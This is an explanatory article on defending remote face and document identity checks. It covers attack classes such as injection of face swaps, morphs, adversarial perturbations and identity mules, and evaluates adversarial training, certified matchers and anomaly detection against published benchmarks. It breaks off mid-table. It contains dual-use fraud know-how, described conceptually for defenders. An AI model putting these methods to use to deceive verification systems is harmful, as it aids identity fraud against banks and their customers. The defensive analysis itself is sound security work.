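# Adversarial training, anomaly detection and monitoring as defences for AI identity verification

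## How online identity checks work and how they are cheated

Remote identity verification checks over the internet that people are who they claim to be. Banks use it to open accounts, governments to issue digital credentials, and online platforms to tie an account to a real person. In finance it forms part of "know your customer" (KYC), the duty of banks to find out who their customers are. An applicant uses a phone or laptop to submit images of an identity document and her face. Nobody from the bank meets her, and often no employee looks at the images. This is convenient for both sides, but everything the bank learns about her comes through a camera and a connection that she controls.

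Attackers exploit that control. Engineers can respond by training models on attacks (adversarial training), flagging inputs that look abnormal (anomaly detection), or watching behaviour across many sessions (monitoring). How much each defence helps depends on where in the process the attack happens.

### From passport photo to decision

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), a study of face-swapping fraud, describes how know-your-customer (KYC) systems commonly check a government-issued document and compare a live face with it. In practice, a customer opening a bank account from home goes through five steps.

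A user first photographs her passport. Software reads the name, date of birth and document number, looks for signs of forgery, and crops out the portrait. If the passport has a chip that her phone can read, the system can get a digitally signed copy of the portrait from it, which is much harder to fake than a printed page. Then she takes a selfie, usually a short video.

The next step is the liveness check, also known as presentation attack detection, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. Some versions only analyse the images for traces of paper, a screen or a mask. Others ask the user to blink, smile or turn their head, or flash light from the phone's screen onto the user's face and look for the reflection. The premise, as Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof* explains, is that movement suggests a real person is present, and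 it holds only if the video comes from the camera.

The matcher then compares the selfie with the passport portrait. Finally, software combines these results with whatever else the bank knows about the session and approves the application, refuses it, or asks for a further check, such as another document or a human review.

Each step tests something different. An applicant can present a real document while wearing a mask, or show a live face with a forged document. None of the steps tests whether the applicant wants the account for their own use.

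### How the matcher decides

The matcher is a neural network that turns a face image into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically several hundred entries long. Training pushes vectors of the same person to point in similar directions and vectors of different people to point apart. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

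The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In a simplified example with three-entry vectors, the passport portrait might give (2, 1, 2) and the applicant's selfie (2, 2, 1). Both vectors have length 3, and their dot product is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Dividing by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of 8/9, or 0.89. A stranger's selfie that gives (1, −2, 2), also of length 3, scores (2 − 2 + 4)/9, or 0.44. If the bank sets its threshold at 0.6, the matcher accepts the applicant and rejects the stranger. At a threshold of 0.9, it rejects both.

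Faces age, grow beards and sit in bad light, and some strangers look alike, so no threshold gets rid of every error. A lower one lets in more strangers and a higher one locks out more customers. The liveness check has a threshold of its own and the same trade-off. Four rates describe the errors, and each is a simple count (the numbers in the last column are invented):

| Rate | Cases that go into the count | What counts as an error | Example |
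|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate | Comparisons of two different people | The matcher accepts them as one person | 10 of 10,000 = 0.1% |
| False non-match rate | Comparisons of a person with themselves | The matcher rejects the pair | 20 of 1,000 = 2% |
| APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) | Attacks on the liveness check | The check accepts the attack as genuine | 6 of 200 = 3% |
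| BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | Genuine users at the liveness check | The check flags the user as an attack | 15 of 1,000 = 1.5% |

A "bona fide" user is a genuine person presenting their own face and document. Laboratories report APCER, the share of attacks wrongly classified as bona fide, separately for each type of attack, because a check that stops every printed photo may still let through half the masks.

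How these rates affect a bank depends on what share of its applicants are attackers. If 1,000 of 100,000 applications are attacks, a liveness check with the APCER and BPCER in the table stops 970 attackers and lets through 30. It also flags 1,485 of the 99,000 honest applicants. If the bank refused everyone the check flagged, it would turn away about three honest applicants for every two attackers. A defence that catches more attacks therefore cannot be judged without knowing how it changes BPCER.

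The matcher's two error rates have very little to do with fraud. A false match is an accident in which two strangers' faces are similar enough for the software to match them. Someone who holds a victim's photograph up to the camera gets a correct match, because the photograph does show the victim. The liveness check is meant to stop this.

### Where attacks enter

In *Injection attack*, Carta (2025) drew a biometric system as a chain from capture through processing and matching to the decision, and marked nine points where someone could interfere. Carta edited CEN/TS 18099, the European technical specification for testing against injection attacks. Attacks at several of these points, such as overwriting the match score or the stored reference, require ordinary hacking of the provider's own systems. The points that matter most for remote checks are those an applicant can reach from home.

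The industry does not yet share a vocabulary for attacks on identity checks. Singal (2026), in *Beyond 'deepfake'*, reported that researchers at Persona, which sells identity checks, and at the University at Buffalo had launched a Digital Taxonomy of Fraud to provide one for selfie fraud. Sorting attacks by how they enter the system is enough to compare defences, and it gives five classes.

The oldest way to cheat an online identity check is a presentation attack, in which someone shows a real camera something false, such as a printed photo, a screen or a mask. It is still the most common by a wide margin. Persona (2026) analysed more than 27 million fraudulent selfies for its report on the first half of the year, and 86.2 percent were presentation attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Persona sees ‘fraud slop’ pale next to simple presentation attacks*. Most of these attacks were crude,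 and only 23.5 percent of all the fraudulent selfies, including injected ones, had any AI-generated content.

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false images or video into the system, either by making the software accept a fake device as a camera or by swapping the images on their way to the server. Carta says attackers do this because good liveness checks now easily spot a screen held up to the lens, whereas an injected video involves no screen and loses little or no quality on the way. He distinguishes the method of injection from the content injected, which may be a stolen recording, an altered one such as a face swap, or a wholly synthetic face. The distinction matters to defenders because signals from the camera and device may expose the method even when the content looks flawless.

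Injection made up about 14 percent of the fraud attempts in Persona's data, and three-quarters of the injected selfies involved no AI, according to Biometric Update's *Persona links missing camera metadata to higher selfie verification failure rates*. Attackers mostly injected videos of real people. Persona's product architect Coco Tang says many of these come from people who were tricked into sharing a selfie, or who took money without fully understanding what it was for. A detector that looks only for AI-made faces would therefore miss most injected selfies. These shares cover only the attacks one vendor caught among its own customers, and the mix among those it missed could be quite different.

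Attackers can also tamper with the identity document. Carta lists altered documents and paper printouts as physical attacks, and replayed video and digital overlays as digital ones. A forged document can make the rest of the pipeline useless. If a fraudster replaces the portrait on a stolen passport with his own, the liveness check correctly detects a live person and the matcher correctly matches his face to the portrait. A subtler variant is the morph, a portrait blended from two faces so that either person can match it.

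A fourth class of attack uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by computation to make a model commit a chosen error. In the toy matcher above, the stranger's selfie gave (1, −2, 2) and a similarity of 0.44. If a faint pattern added to the image shifts the vector to (1, 0, 2), the similarity to the passport portrait rises to 0.89, as high as the real applicant's, while a human reviewer still sees the stranger. Liveness checks and deepfake detectors are also neural networks, so the same kind of alteration can work on them. The altered image still has to reach the model on paper or by injection, so this class overlaps with the others. Persona's presentation and injection shares add up to 100 percent, so any adversarial examples in its data are already counted in those shares.

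In the last kind of attack, nothing presented to the identity check is false. The Paypers' *Real-time link analysis*, an interview with Persona product manager Anita Ilango, describes identity mules, people whom fraudsters pay to open an account, pass the selfie check and hand over the login. Some operations recruit on the street, while others run something like an office, where people cycle through a standard procedure. Ilango distinguishes mules, who consent, from victims of identity theft and from people coerced in scam compounds. The pipeline cannot distinguish a mule from someone acting under threat, or either of them from an honest customer. Within a single session a mule is by definition a bona fide user, so improving APCER does not help. Ilango says that fraudsters are moving to mules because leading systems now catch most deepfaked selfies. Her company sells such a system, but the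 incentive she describes is plausible because a mule's selfie has no image artefacts to detect.

Real cases mix these classes. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* reports that Spanish police arrested a man in the Murcia region and accuse him of posing as 30 people in 38 attempts to obtain digital certificates. He allegedly combined an injected face swap with lighting that imitated the security features of identity documents. A moment of lag in the video exposed his own face.

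### The attacker who adapts

Thirty-eight attempts give an attacker a lot of practice. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defence works and changes the attack accordingly. A claim that a defence works means little until it specifies what kind of attacker it covers, and that specification has three parts.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, he has the model itself, including its parameters, and can calculate which edits to an image will change the output. In a black-box attack, he sees only the model's answers. A transfer attack lies between the two: he builds the attack on a substitute model of his own and hopes it also works on the target. A method that beats one platform can often be adapted to others with similar vendors, prompts and thresholds, as Biometric Update's article on the deepfake tool points out.

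The number of attempts also matters. If each try has a probability p of passing, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With the 3 percent APCER in the table and 38 tries, that chance is 69 percent. Real tries are not independent. The formula overstates the bank's risk if an attacker keeps using the same bad mask, which will probably fail every time, and understates it if the attacker improves after every failure.

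How fast an attacker can improve depends on the feedback he gets. A bare "we could not verify you" after a day's delay gives him only one bit of information. An instant refusal helps him more, and a numerical score helps even more because he can watch it rise as he changes the image. The World Economic Forum's study recommends that detection software return short reason codes, for example that it suspects a virtual camera, so that reviewers can handle cases and appeals consistently. An applicant who was wrongly refused would want to see that code, but an attacker who saw it would know which part of his set-up to fix.

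### How large the threat is

For a World Economic Forum study published in January 2026, researchers collected 17 face-swapping tools and eight camera-injection tools from darknet forums, Telegram channels and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Most of the face-swappers were meant for entertainment or creative work. Five could swap a face in real time, and three of those also offered a way to feed the result into a live check. Six of the 17 preserved fine facial expressions. The injection tools mostly struggled to keep up with unpredictable prompts. To the researchers, most of them seemed limited against modern systems that combine such prompts with integrity checks inside the app.

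That is less alarming than the study's executive summary, which describes a subset of tools that already deliver convincing real-time impersonation. The findings on face-swapping come from the tools' documentation and websites, whose claims the researchers did not test. Sellers may exaggerate, and people who build tools for parody have no reason to advertise that the tools could deceive a bank. The collection is also a year and a half old, and the researchers expected the tools to become less limited soon. The study does establish that the components were available to anyone who looked for them.

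*Weaponized AI* (2026), a white paper by the security company Group-IB, gives the most specific figure for attacks on a real target. Group-IB's fraud team helped one financial institution identify 8,065 attempts to use AI-generated photos to get past the identity check for loan applications. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* describes these as injection attacks on the liveness check. The team found 5,702 fraudulent accounts and 88 devices. Group-IB dates the attempts to January to August 2025 but places 1,618 "of those" in the last four months of 2024, so the total may cover a full year.

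The white paper gives no success rate. Counts of detected attempts do not show how many attacks succeeded, because an attack that fools every check is never counted. A better detector can also raise the number of recorded attacks while reducing the damage. Growth figures have the same flaw. Both Carta and the World Economic Forum repeat the verification vendor iProov's figure of a 783 percent rise in injection attacks in 2024, and neither gives the starting number.

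Figures for successful attacks are rare. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026) reported that police in Jiaozhou, in Shandong province, had broken up a group that allegedly registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts on Chinese platforms by injecting videos made from stolen photos. If the allegation is true, face checks failed on a large scale. But the report comes from a minor outlet, and without the number of failed attempts, nobody can calculate the attackers' success rate.

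### What each defence can see

The three defences differ in the evidence they use. Adversarial training uses attacks that the developers know about when they train the model. In the strict sense, they generate adversarial examples against the model and train it to classify them correctly. This directly targets attacks that alter an image's pixels, but it depends on the training attacks resembling later ones. The training does not cover a fraudster who uses a different kind of alteration, or a mule, whose selfie is not altered at all.

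An anomaly detection model learns what normal inputs look like and flags those that differ. Its purest form, the one-class model, trains only on bona fide samples. Because it needs no examples of an attack to catch one, it is attractive against new masks or forgeries. However, an input can be unusual without being fraudulent. An honest applicant using an old phone in a dim kitchen may get a higher anomaly score than a well-made face swap. If the model flags her, the error counts towards the BPCER, the share of bona fide presentations wrongly classified as attacks.

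Monitoring uses records of many sessions, accounts and devices to find attacks that no single session reveals. One form, stateful detection, compares each new query with earlier ones to spot someone searching for a successful attack. Monitoring has little evidence to use at a first attempt and is most useful when attackers repeat themselves, which they have an economic incentive to do. Ilango observes that fraudsters often reuse devices and document templates while changing only a name or a portrait. The attempts that Group-IB counted fit that pattern. If the 88 devices account for all of them, each device made about 90 attempts on average, at a single institution.

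## Adversarial training of face matchers and fake-face detectors

Neural networks learn from ordinary images, which contain nothing like the faint patterns that attackers compute to mislead the networks. Adversarial training supplies such patterns by repeatedly attacking the model while it learns. The method works well against a narrow kind of attack, and recent tests show roughly where its limits are.

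### The training loop

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make a model's average loss small. The loss L is a number that is close to zero when the model gives the right answer with confidence and grows as the answer gets worse. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause by changing the image slightly:

min over θ of the average over all images of [ max over |η| ≤ ε of L(f(x + η), y) ]

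Here x is a training image, y its correct label, f the model with parameters θ, and η the perturbation, a list of small changes to the pixel values. ε caps the change to any single value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 8/255 lets the attacker change each red, green or blue value by up to 8, which people hardly notice. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the developer solves the outer minimisation.

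A small face crop of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 values. If shifting each one by eight steps moves the model's output slightly in the same direction, the total change can be large.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark of attacks and defences for face matchers, adapted the loop to faces. For each training image it runs as follows:

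1. Start with a perturbation η of zeros or small random values.
2. Add η to the image, run the model and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every entry of η by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss: η ← η + α · sign(gradient).
5. Cut any entry that has gone past the limit back to ε or −ε. This is the projection.
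6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.
7. Adjust the parameters θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed image, and go on to the next image.

The name is a little confusing, because steps 2 to 5 increase the loss and only step 7 reduces it. Yang and colleagues used a limit of 8/255, a step of 1/255 and nine repetitions. With these settings, a pixel value that starts at 120 and rises by 1 at every repetition would reach 129, but the projection limits it to 128.

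Nine repetitions plus the final update require about ten passes through the model per image instead of one, so training takes roughly ten times as much computation. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) also note the longer training time in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*. The loop may also stop at a mild perturbation when a more damaging one exists within the same limit, in which case the model trains against the mild one.

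### What changes for a matcher

A deepfake detector chooses between two labels, real and fake, so it is obvious what counts as a wrong answer. A matcher has no such list, because the people it will compare mostly sign up after its training has ended. Yang and colleagues therefore define attacks on matchers by the squared distance between two face vectors:

D = |f(x₁) − f(x₂)|²

When both vectors have length 1, D equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. In the earlier toy example, the real applicant's similarity of 0.89 becomes a distance of 0.22, the stranger's 0.44 becomes 1.11, and the threshold of 0.6 becomes 0.8. An attacker who wants to impersonate the applicant perturbs his own selfie to make D as small as possible, and he succeeds once D falls below 0.8. Someone who wants to avoid recognition makes D between two photographs of himself as large as possible, which matters when an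 authority searches its records for people who already hold a document under another name.

Developers commonly train a matcher to classify the people in its training set. Each person gets a reference vector, and the loss falls as the vector of a photograph turns towards that person's reference and away from everyone else's. Because the loss depends on similarities between vectors, developers can use PGD to increase it in the usual way. After training, they discard the reference vectors and keep the network that produces face vectors. But the attacks used in training only push a face away from its owner's reference. The protection has to carry over to a different attack, in which a fraudster pushes his face towards one chosen victim whom the model has never seen.

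Adversarial training made face matchers harder to fool in Yang and colleagues' tests. They attacked each matcher with full knowledge of its parameters and recorded the smallest perturbation that led to a successful impersonation. For an iterative attack much like PGD, the median was between 0.8 and 1.4 brightness steps out of 255 across 15 undefended matchers, and between 10 and 12.7 steps across six adversarially trained ones, an improvement by a factor of 7 to 16. This attack limited the largest change to any one value, which was the only kind of limit used in the matchers' adversarial training. When Yang and colleagues limited the total change to the image instead, the improvement fell to a factor of 3 to 7.

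### The price in accuracy

The hardened matchers were also less accurate. On a standard set of photograph pairs, they judged between 85 and 91.3 percent correctly, compared with 98.2 to 99.7 percent for the undefended matchers, all but two of which scored above 99 percent. These are research models from 2020, and it is unknown how much accuracy a current commercial matcher would lose if hardened.

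Some loss of accuracy is to be expected. A robust matcher has to give nearly the same vector to every image within the limit around a photograph, so it has to ignore differences that small, including some that distinguish two people who look alike.

A variant from 2019 called TRADES makes this trade-off explicit. It splits the objective into two terms:

min over θ of the average of [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over |η| ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x + η)) ]

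The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far the worst perturbation moves the model's output, regardless of the correct label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The developer chooses the weight β.

Suppose a detector gives a genuine selfie a 90 percent probability of being genuine, and the worst perturbation lowers that to 60 percent. The ordinary loss on the unaltered selfie is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and the divergence between the two outputs is 0.23. With β at 1, the total is 0.33, and a third of it comes from the ordinary loss. With β at 6, the total is 1.46, and nearly all of it comes from the divergence, which penalises unstable output. The standard min-max objective would use only −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and would ignore the model's output on the unaltered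 selfie.

TRADES improved matchers only slightly. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the TRADES matcher withstood somewhat larger perturbations in most attacks than the matcher given standard adversarial training, and its accuracy was 91.0 percent, compared with 91.3 percent for the standard one. TRADES lets a developer choose how to balance accuracy against robustness, but at the setting they used, the matcher was still less accurate than undefended matchers.

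### Other things called "adversarial"

Researchers who study liveness checks use the same vocabulary for methods with a different purpose. What they often call adversarial learning trains two networks against each other and doesn't require small perturbations.

One form of adversarial training generates new kinds of spoof. In *Attack-Agnostic Deep Face Anti-Spoofing*, Liu, Tan and colleagues trained a generator to add the traces of a known spoof, such as a print or a screen, to a picture of a live face. Another network then shifts the picture away from the known types, in whatever direction the current liveness model handles worst. The liveness model trains on these new spoofs along with real spoofs. In their main example, it estimates depth, because a live face has relief and a picture of one is flat. They report better detection of both familiar and unfamiliar spoofs with three different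 liveness models.

Liu and colleagues call this adversarial training, and it does have a min-max structure. But their generator redraws the whole image, constrained only by a penalty for straying too far from the original content. Training this way exposes a liveness model to the kind of variation that unfamiliar printers and screens produce, but not to PGD noise.

Another version of adversarial training aligns features across datasets. A second network is trained to predict from the liveness model's internal features which dataset an image came from, while the liveness model is trained to produce features that make this prediction fail. The aim is to stop the liveness model from relying on the camera or the lighting. Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) report that such variations can reduce liveness detectors from near-perfect to nearly random performance. A bank whose vendor advertises adversarial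 methods should ask which kind the vendor means.

### Five deepfake detectors under attack

The most detailed recent test of adversarial training on fake-face detectors comes from the French technology company Thales. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) used three methods to attack five detectors published between 2017 and 2023. The first, PGD, takes several small steps, and the second, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single large one. The third, FPBA, targets fake-image detectors and alters both an image's pixels and its frequencies, which are its mixture of fine and coarse detail. No attack could change a pixel value by more than 9/255.

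They then retrained each detector from scratch on 80 percent clean and 20 percent adversarial images. They trained some versions on one attack and others on two or all three. For some versions, the adversarial images came only from the detector's own architecture, and for others they also came from substitute models.

All training used FaceForensics++, a public collection of real and manipulated videos. The tests used other videos from the same collection or images from Celeb-DF-V2, whose face-swapping method did not appear in the training data. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over detectors and attacks. "Same model" means the attacker computed the perturbation on an undefended copy of the architecture under test.

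| Adversarial images in training | Same model, same data | Different model, same data | Same model, different data | Different model, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| PGD with substitute models | 16.1 | 14.4 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| All three attacks | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three with substitute models | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

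On familiar data, training on all three attacks cut their success rate from 85.7 to 1.1 percent when the attacker's detector was the same as the defender's, but only from 68.7 to 20.1 percent when it was different. Using substitute models lowered the second rate to 6.2 percent but raised the first to 5.2 percent. For a bank this trade-off is worthwhile, because an attacker is more likely to have a different detector than an exact copy of the bank's.

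The benefit disappears on unfamiliar data. With all three attacks in the training set, the attacks' success rate against a different model rose from 55.8 to 60.8 percent. The best result in this setting was 48.9 percent, about the error rate of random guessing, and came from training on FPBA with substitute models. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors overfitted to the traces of the training attacks. They give no error ranges, so the five-point rise may mean little, but there is no sign of the large gains seen on familiar data.

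"Different data" here refers only to the test images, because both the attacked detectors and the substitute models were trained on FaceForensics++. The benchmark's success rate is the share of attacked images that the detector gets wrong, so on Celeb-DF-V2 it probably includes many images that the detector would have misjudged without any attack.

The results on clean images support that suspicion. Serrano and colleagues measured them by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine image, so guessing gives 50 percent. The undefended detectors scored 95.4 percent on FaceForensics++ and 79.8 percent on Celeb-DF-V2. After adversarial training, the scores were 94.3 to 95.5 percent on FaceForensics++ and 81.7 to 82.9 percent on Celeb-DF-V2.

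Adversarial training barely reduced the detector's performance on clean images, unlike that of the matchers. One likely reason is that four-fifths of the training images were clean. AUC can also understate the loss, because it does not depend on a threshold. A bank has to set a threshold, and the benchmark does not show how many genuine users a hardened detector would flag at that threshold.

To see what happens with an unfamiliar attack, Serrano and colleagues trained on two attacks and tested with the third. The next table compares the results with the success of the same attack on undefended detectors, again in percent:

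| Attack left out of training | Same model and data: undefended | Same model and data: trained on the other two | Different model and data: undefended | Different model and data: trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6 | 29.7 | 66.7 | 72.9 |
| FGSM | 71.7 | 29.7 | 49.2 | 56.5 |
| FPBA | 85.8 | 35.7 | 51.5 | 66.2 |

Adversarial training gives detectors some protection against a new attack on familiar data, but much less than when they had already seen every attack and reached 1.1 percent. When the model and data were also different, all three unseen attacks worked better against the adversarially trained detectors than against the undefended ones.

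### Old attacks on new models

Serrano and colleagues made all the benchmark's test examples on the five original, undefended detectors and never attacked the hardened ones directly. Their best figure, 1.1 percent, therefore shows that a hardened detector resists images that fooled its predecessor, but not that it would resist a white-box attacker, who would run the PGD loop on the hardened detector itself.

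The results for single detectors suggest that he would do much better. After training on PGD alone, no detector let through more than 0.3 percent of the PGD images, but FGSM images succeeded 31 percent of the time on average. FGSM is a cruder method whose perturbations obey the same limit of 9/255, so a detector that withstood the worst perturbation within that limit would also withstand FGSM. The PGD-trained detectors did not, so a new search could still find perturbations that fool them.

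The way the detectors were trained may explain this. The min-max objective requires attacks to be recomputed against the current model throughout training, but Serrano and colleagues describe adding a fixed set of adversarial images to the training data. A detector can learn to recognise the traces in such a set. The detectors scored nearly perfectly on PGD images, better than their AUC of 95 percent on clean images would suggest, which fits that explanation.

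A transfer attack from an older model is still a realistic threat. An attacker may have a public detector that resembles the bank's, or images that worked last month, and the columns for familiar data help show how the defence would perform against him. They do not cover an attacker who adapts to the defence, so testing against one requires new attacks.

Both collections consist of manipulated videos, and neither contains selfies taken in a banking app. Serrano and colleagues leave the effect of media compression to later work, although compression can disturb fine perturbations during upload to a server.

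### Training a liveness check on hard examples

There is much less evidence for liveness checks. Zakariyya tried a related technique, called online hard example mining, in *Robustness of AI-Based Face Presentation Attack Detection in Identity Proofing*, a 2026 study at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Within each batch of training images, the technique gives more weight to those that are hardest for the model to classify, so training concentrates on borderline cases, where a small perturbation is most likely to change the decision. The technique does not itself search for the worst perturbation.

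Zakariyya tested two models on 455 bona fide images and 1,200 images of presentation attacks from CASIA-FASD, a public dataset. He altered images with FGSM, at a limit of 8/255, and with the Shadow attack. Hard example mining improved robustness in both settings. In one case, a vision transformer detected the Shadow attack with an AUC of 96.75 percent.

That figure is encouraging, but it is hard to convert into the error rates a bank needs. If the bank wanted to flag no more than 1 percent of bona fide users, the threshold would depend on the four or five most suspicious-looking of the 455 genuine images, so another sample of that size could give quite a different APCER.

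Zakariyya acknowledges that the study covers one dataset and two attack settings. It leaves out morphs, injection through virtual cameras, document fraud, differences between demographic groups and complete identity-checking workflows, and he calls for tests on other datasets and in operation. Given the collapse across datasets that Lorenz and colleagues describe, a result on one dataset justifies further testing but not yet a purchase.

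### A guarantee for small changes

Every result so far depends on which attacks the researchers tried. A certified defence instead provides a proof that, for a given image, no perturbation within a given limit changes the decision, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

Most certification methods were designed for classifiers and work by bounding how far the score of each class can move. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, point out that a matcher has no fixed classes to score, and that it compares vectors by angle. They proved that certification is possible all the same if the network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never moves further than its input:

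|g(x + η) − g(x)| ≤ |η|

Here g(x) is the face vector before the software scales it to length 1, and |η| is the size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Simple geometry shows why this helps. If the vector has length r, a perturbation of total size s, smaller than r, can turn it by an angle of at most arcsin(s/r). A matcher that rejects a stranger will go on rejecting him as long as that angle is smaller than the one by which he misses the threshold. He therefore stays out whenever

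s < r · sin(angle by which he misses the threshold)

In the toy example, the stranger's vector was (1, −2, 2), with length 3. His similarity of 0.44 corresponds to an angle of about 63.6 degrees, and the threshold of 0.6 corresponds to 53.1 degrees, so he misses by 10.5 degrees. If the toy network were 1-Lipschitz and pixel values ran from 0 to 1, no perturbation with a total size below 3 × sin 10.5°, or about 0.55, could make the matcher accept him. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 37,632 values of a small face image, changes each value by about 0.7 of a brightness step out of 255.

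The numbers are invented, but small guarantees are a real problem. Paik and colleagues found that applying a training method to typical face recognition systems gave only a very small certified limit, and they proposed another method to enlarge it. They also found that the limit is proportional to the length of the vector, as in the formula above.

A certificate, however large, guarantees only that the matcher treats all images very close to one particular image in the same way. A wholly synthetic face is a new image, not a slightly altered version of the attacker's selfie, so a certificate for the selfie does not cover it. If the matcher accepts the synthetic face, a certificate for that face guarantees only that the matcher will also accept its near copies.

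Certificates for face matchers don't cover masks or replays, for similar reasons. A mask can change a pixel value from 40 to 200, almost 18 times the change allowed in the Thales benchmark. A replayed video of the victim needs no perturbation, and a certificate for the matcher doesn't show whether a live person is in front of the camera. Adversarial training with small perturbations has the same limits, and it doesn't prove that the matcher is robust within them.

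### Synthetic faces against hardened matchers

Kim, Paik and colleagues at Hanyang University in Seoul have since demonstrated an attack beyond that boundary. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), they generated synthetic faces that a matcher accepts as a chosen person but that look to people like someone else. They counted an attempt as a success only if the matcher accepted the face and the face had a visible attribute that the target lacked, such as a different gender.

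More than 93 percent of attacks on a commercial face-comparison service succeeded at its default threshold in the most effective set-up. The attackers sent only one batch of 100 images, fixed in advance. In the other set-ups, 67 to 91 percent succeeded. At the much stricter threshold that the provider recommends for law enforcement, the success rate fell to between 0 and 13.7 percent, but it reached 41 percent in a further test on photographs of celebrities.

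Kim and colleagues also made synthetic faces from their own selfies and used them as profile pictures on dating apps. They then passed the apps' live face verification with their real faces and received verification badges for pictures of visibly different people. Only the reference image was fake, so the attack would be harder at a bank that compares the selfie with the signed portrait on a passport chip.

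They went on to test the attack on four adversarially trained matchers and on Paik's certified one. For each they set the threshold at which one comparison in 1,000 between strangers produces a false match:

| Matcher | Genuine pairs accepted | Synthetic faces accepted as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Four adversarially trained matchers | 13–52% | 0% |
| Certified matcher | 84% | 76–91% |

The zero is weaker evidence for adversarial training than it appears, because at that threshold even the best of the four matchers would reject almost half of all honest customers, and the worst would reject 87 percent. The matchers come from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, which reports accuracies of 85 to 91 percent. Those figures barely reflect the problem because they assume whichever threshold gives the fewest errors overall.

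Kim and colleagues also tried that more lenient threshold, using a version of the attack that sends no queries to the target. Between 4 and 83 percent of the synthetic faces now got past the adversarially trained matchers, depending on the matcher and the type of face. Even without an attack, the matchers accepted between 7 and 17 percent of ordinary strangers at this threshold, and neither threshold would be acceptable to a bank.

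The reason the main attack failed completely at the strict threshold is uncertain. Kim and colleagues suggest that the hardened matchers produce scores with an unusual distribution, which misled the attackers' calculations. The version without queries supports this explanation, since it did slightly better at the same threshold, with success rates of up to 12 percent. If they are right, part of the protection came from a mismatch between the attackers' own model and the target, and an attacker who adapted to the hardened matcher might do better, though they did not test this.

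The certified matcher was the more usable of the two kinds, but it offered almost no protection against synthetic faces. Its proof covers only small changes, so this result does not contradict it. A conventional perturbation attack on the matcher succeeded in about a quarter of cases, using changes far larger than researchers normally allow.

Other measures may work better against this attack. The researchers trained a prototype matcher that can operate at a higher threshold, and it accepted between 2.5 and 15.5 percent of synthetic faces, compared with 97 to 100 percent for two standard matchers. They warn that raising the threshold of an existing matcher would reject too many genuine users.

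A simpler defence is to return only "accept" or "reject", because the attack on the commercial service relied on its numerical scores. Kim and colleagues worry that this could conflict with the EU's AI Act and data protection law, which they read as giving people a right to an explanation, usually a confidence score. But a refused applicant can do little with a similarity score of 0.57, and a bank could explain its decision in words.

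## Detecting abnormal faces and documents

Withholding scores slows an attacker's search, but it doesn't help a model recognise a kind of attack that its developers have no examples of. Anomaly detection is meant to do that by flagging images that differ from normal ones. It works less well in practice than in theory, because genuine images vary a great deal and good forgeries closely resemble them.

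### Why examples of attacks are not enough

Most liveness checks are two-class models, trained on labelled images of live faces and of attacks. Training rewards any feature that separates the two groups. For example, the model can learn to recognise attacks by a tablet's pixel pattern if every replayed video in the collection ran on that tablet. It can also learn to recognise live faces by daylight if the researchers recorded them all beside a window.

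Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing*, distinguish two ways later images can differ from such a collection. Covariate shift is a change unrelated to fraud, such as a different phone, lighting or background, and a bank's customers cause it every day. Semantic shift is a new kind of attack, such as a silicone mask when the model was trained only on paper and screen attacks, and attackers cause it whenever it is profitable.

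Laboratory scores look excellent when neither shift occurs. In *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators*, Khan (2026) trained a small two-class model for phones and tested it on held-out videos from the same collections. The model made no errors on two collections of printed photos and replayed videos. The average of its two error rates was 0.44 percent on the OULU-NPU collection, which was recorded with six phones, and 3.11 percent on a collection with 14 categories of attack.

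Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, measured how error rates change when a detector is tested on a different collection from the one it was trained on. They took 24 foundation models, which are large networks trained on general images, and left them unaltered except for adding a final layer. They trained this layer, which had a few thousand weights at most, to classify faces as live or attack from the network's output. They trained it on one of four public collections and tested it on all four. They did the same with two specialist liveness models, DeepPixBiS and FSFM-FAS, but trained all of their weights. The table gives the average of APCER and BPCER in percent, where guessing would score 50.

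| Model | Tested on the same collection | Tested on other collections |
|---|---|---|
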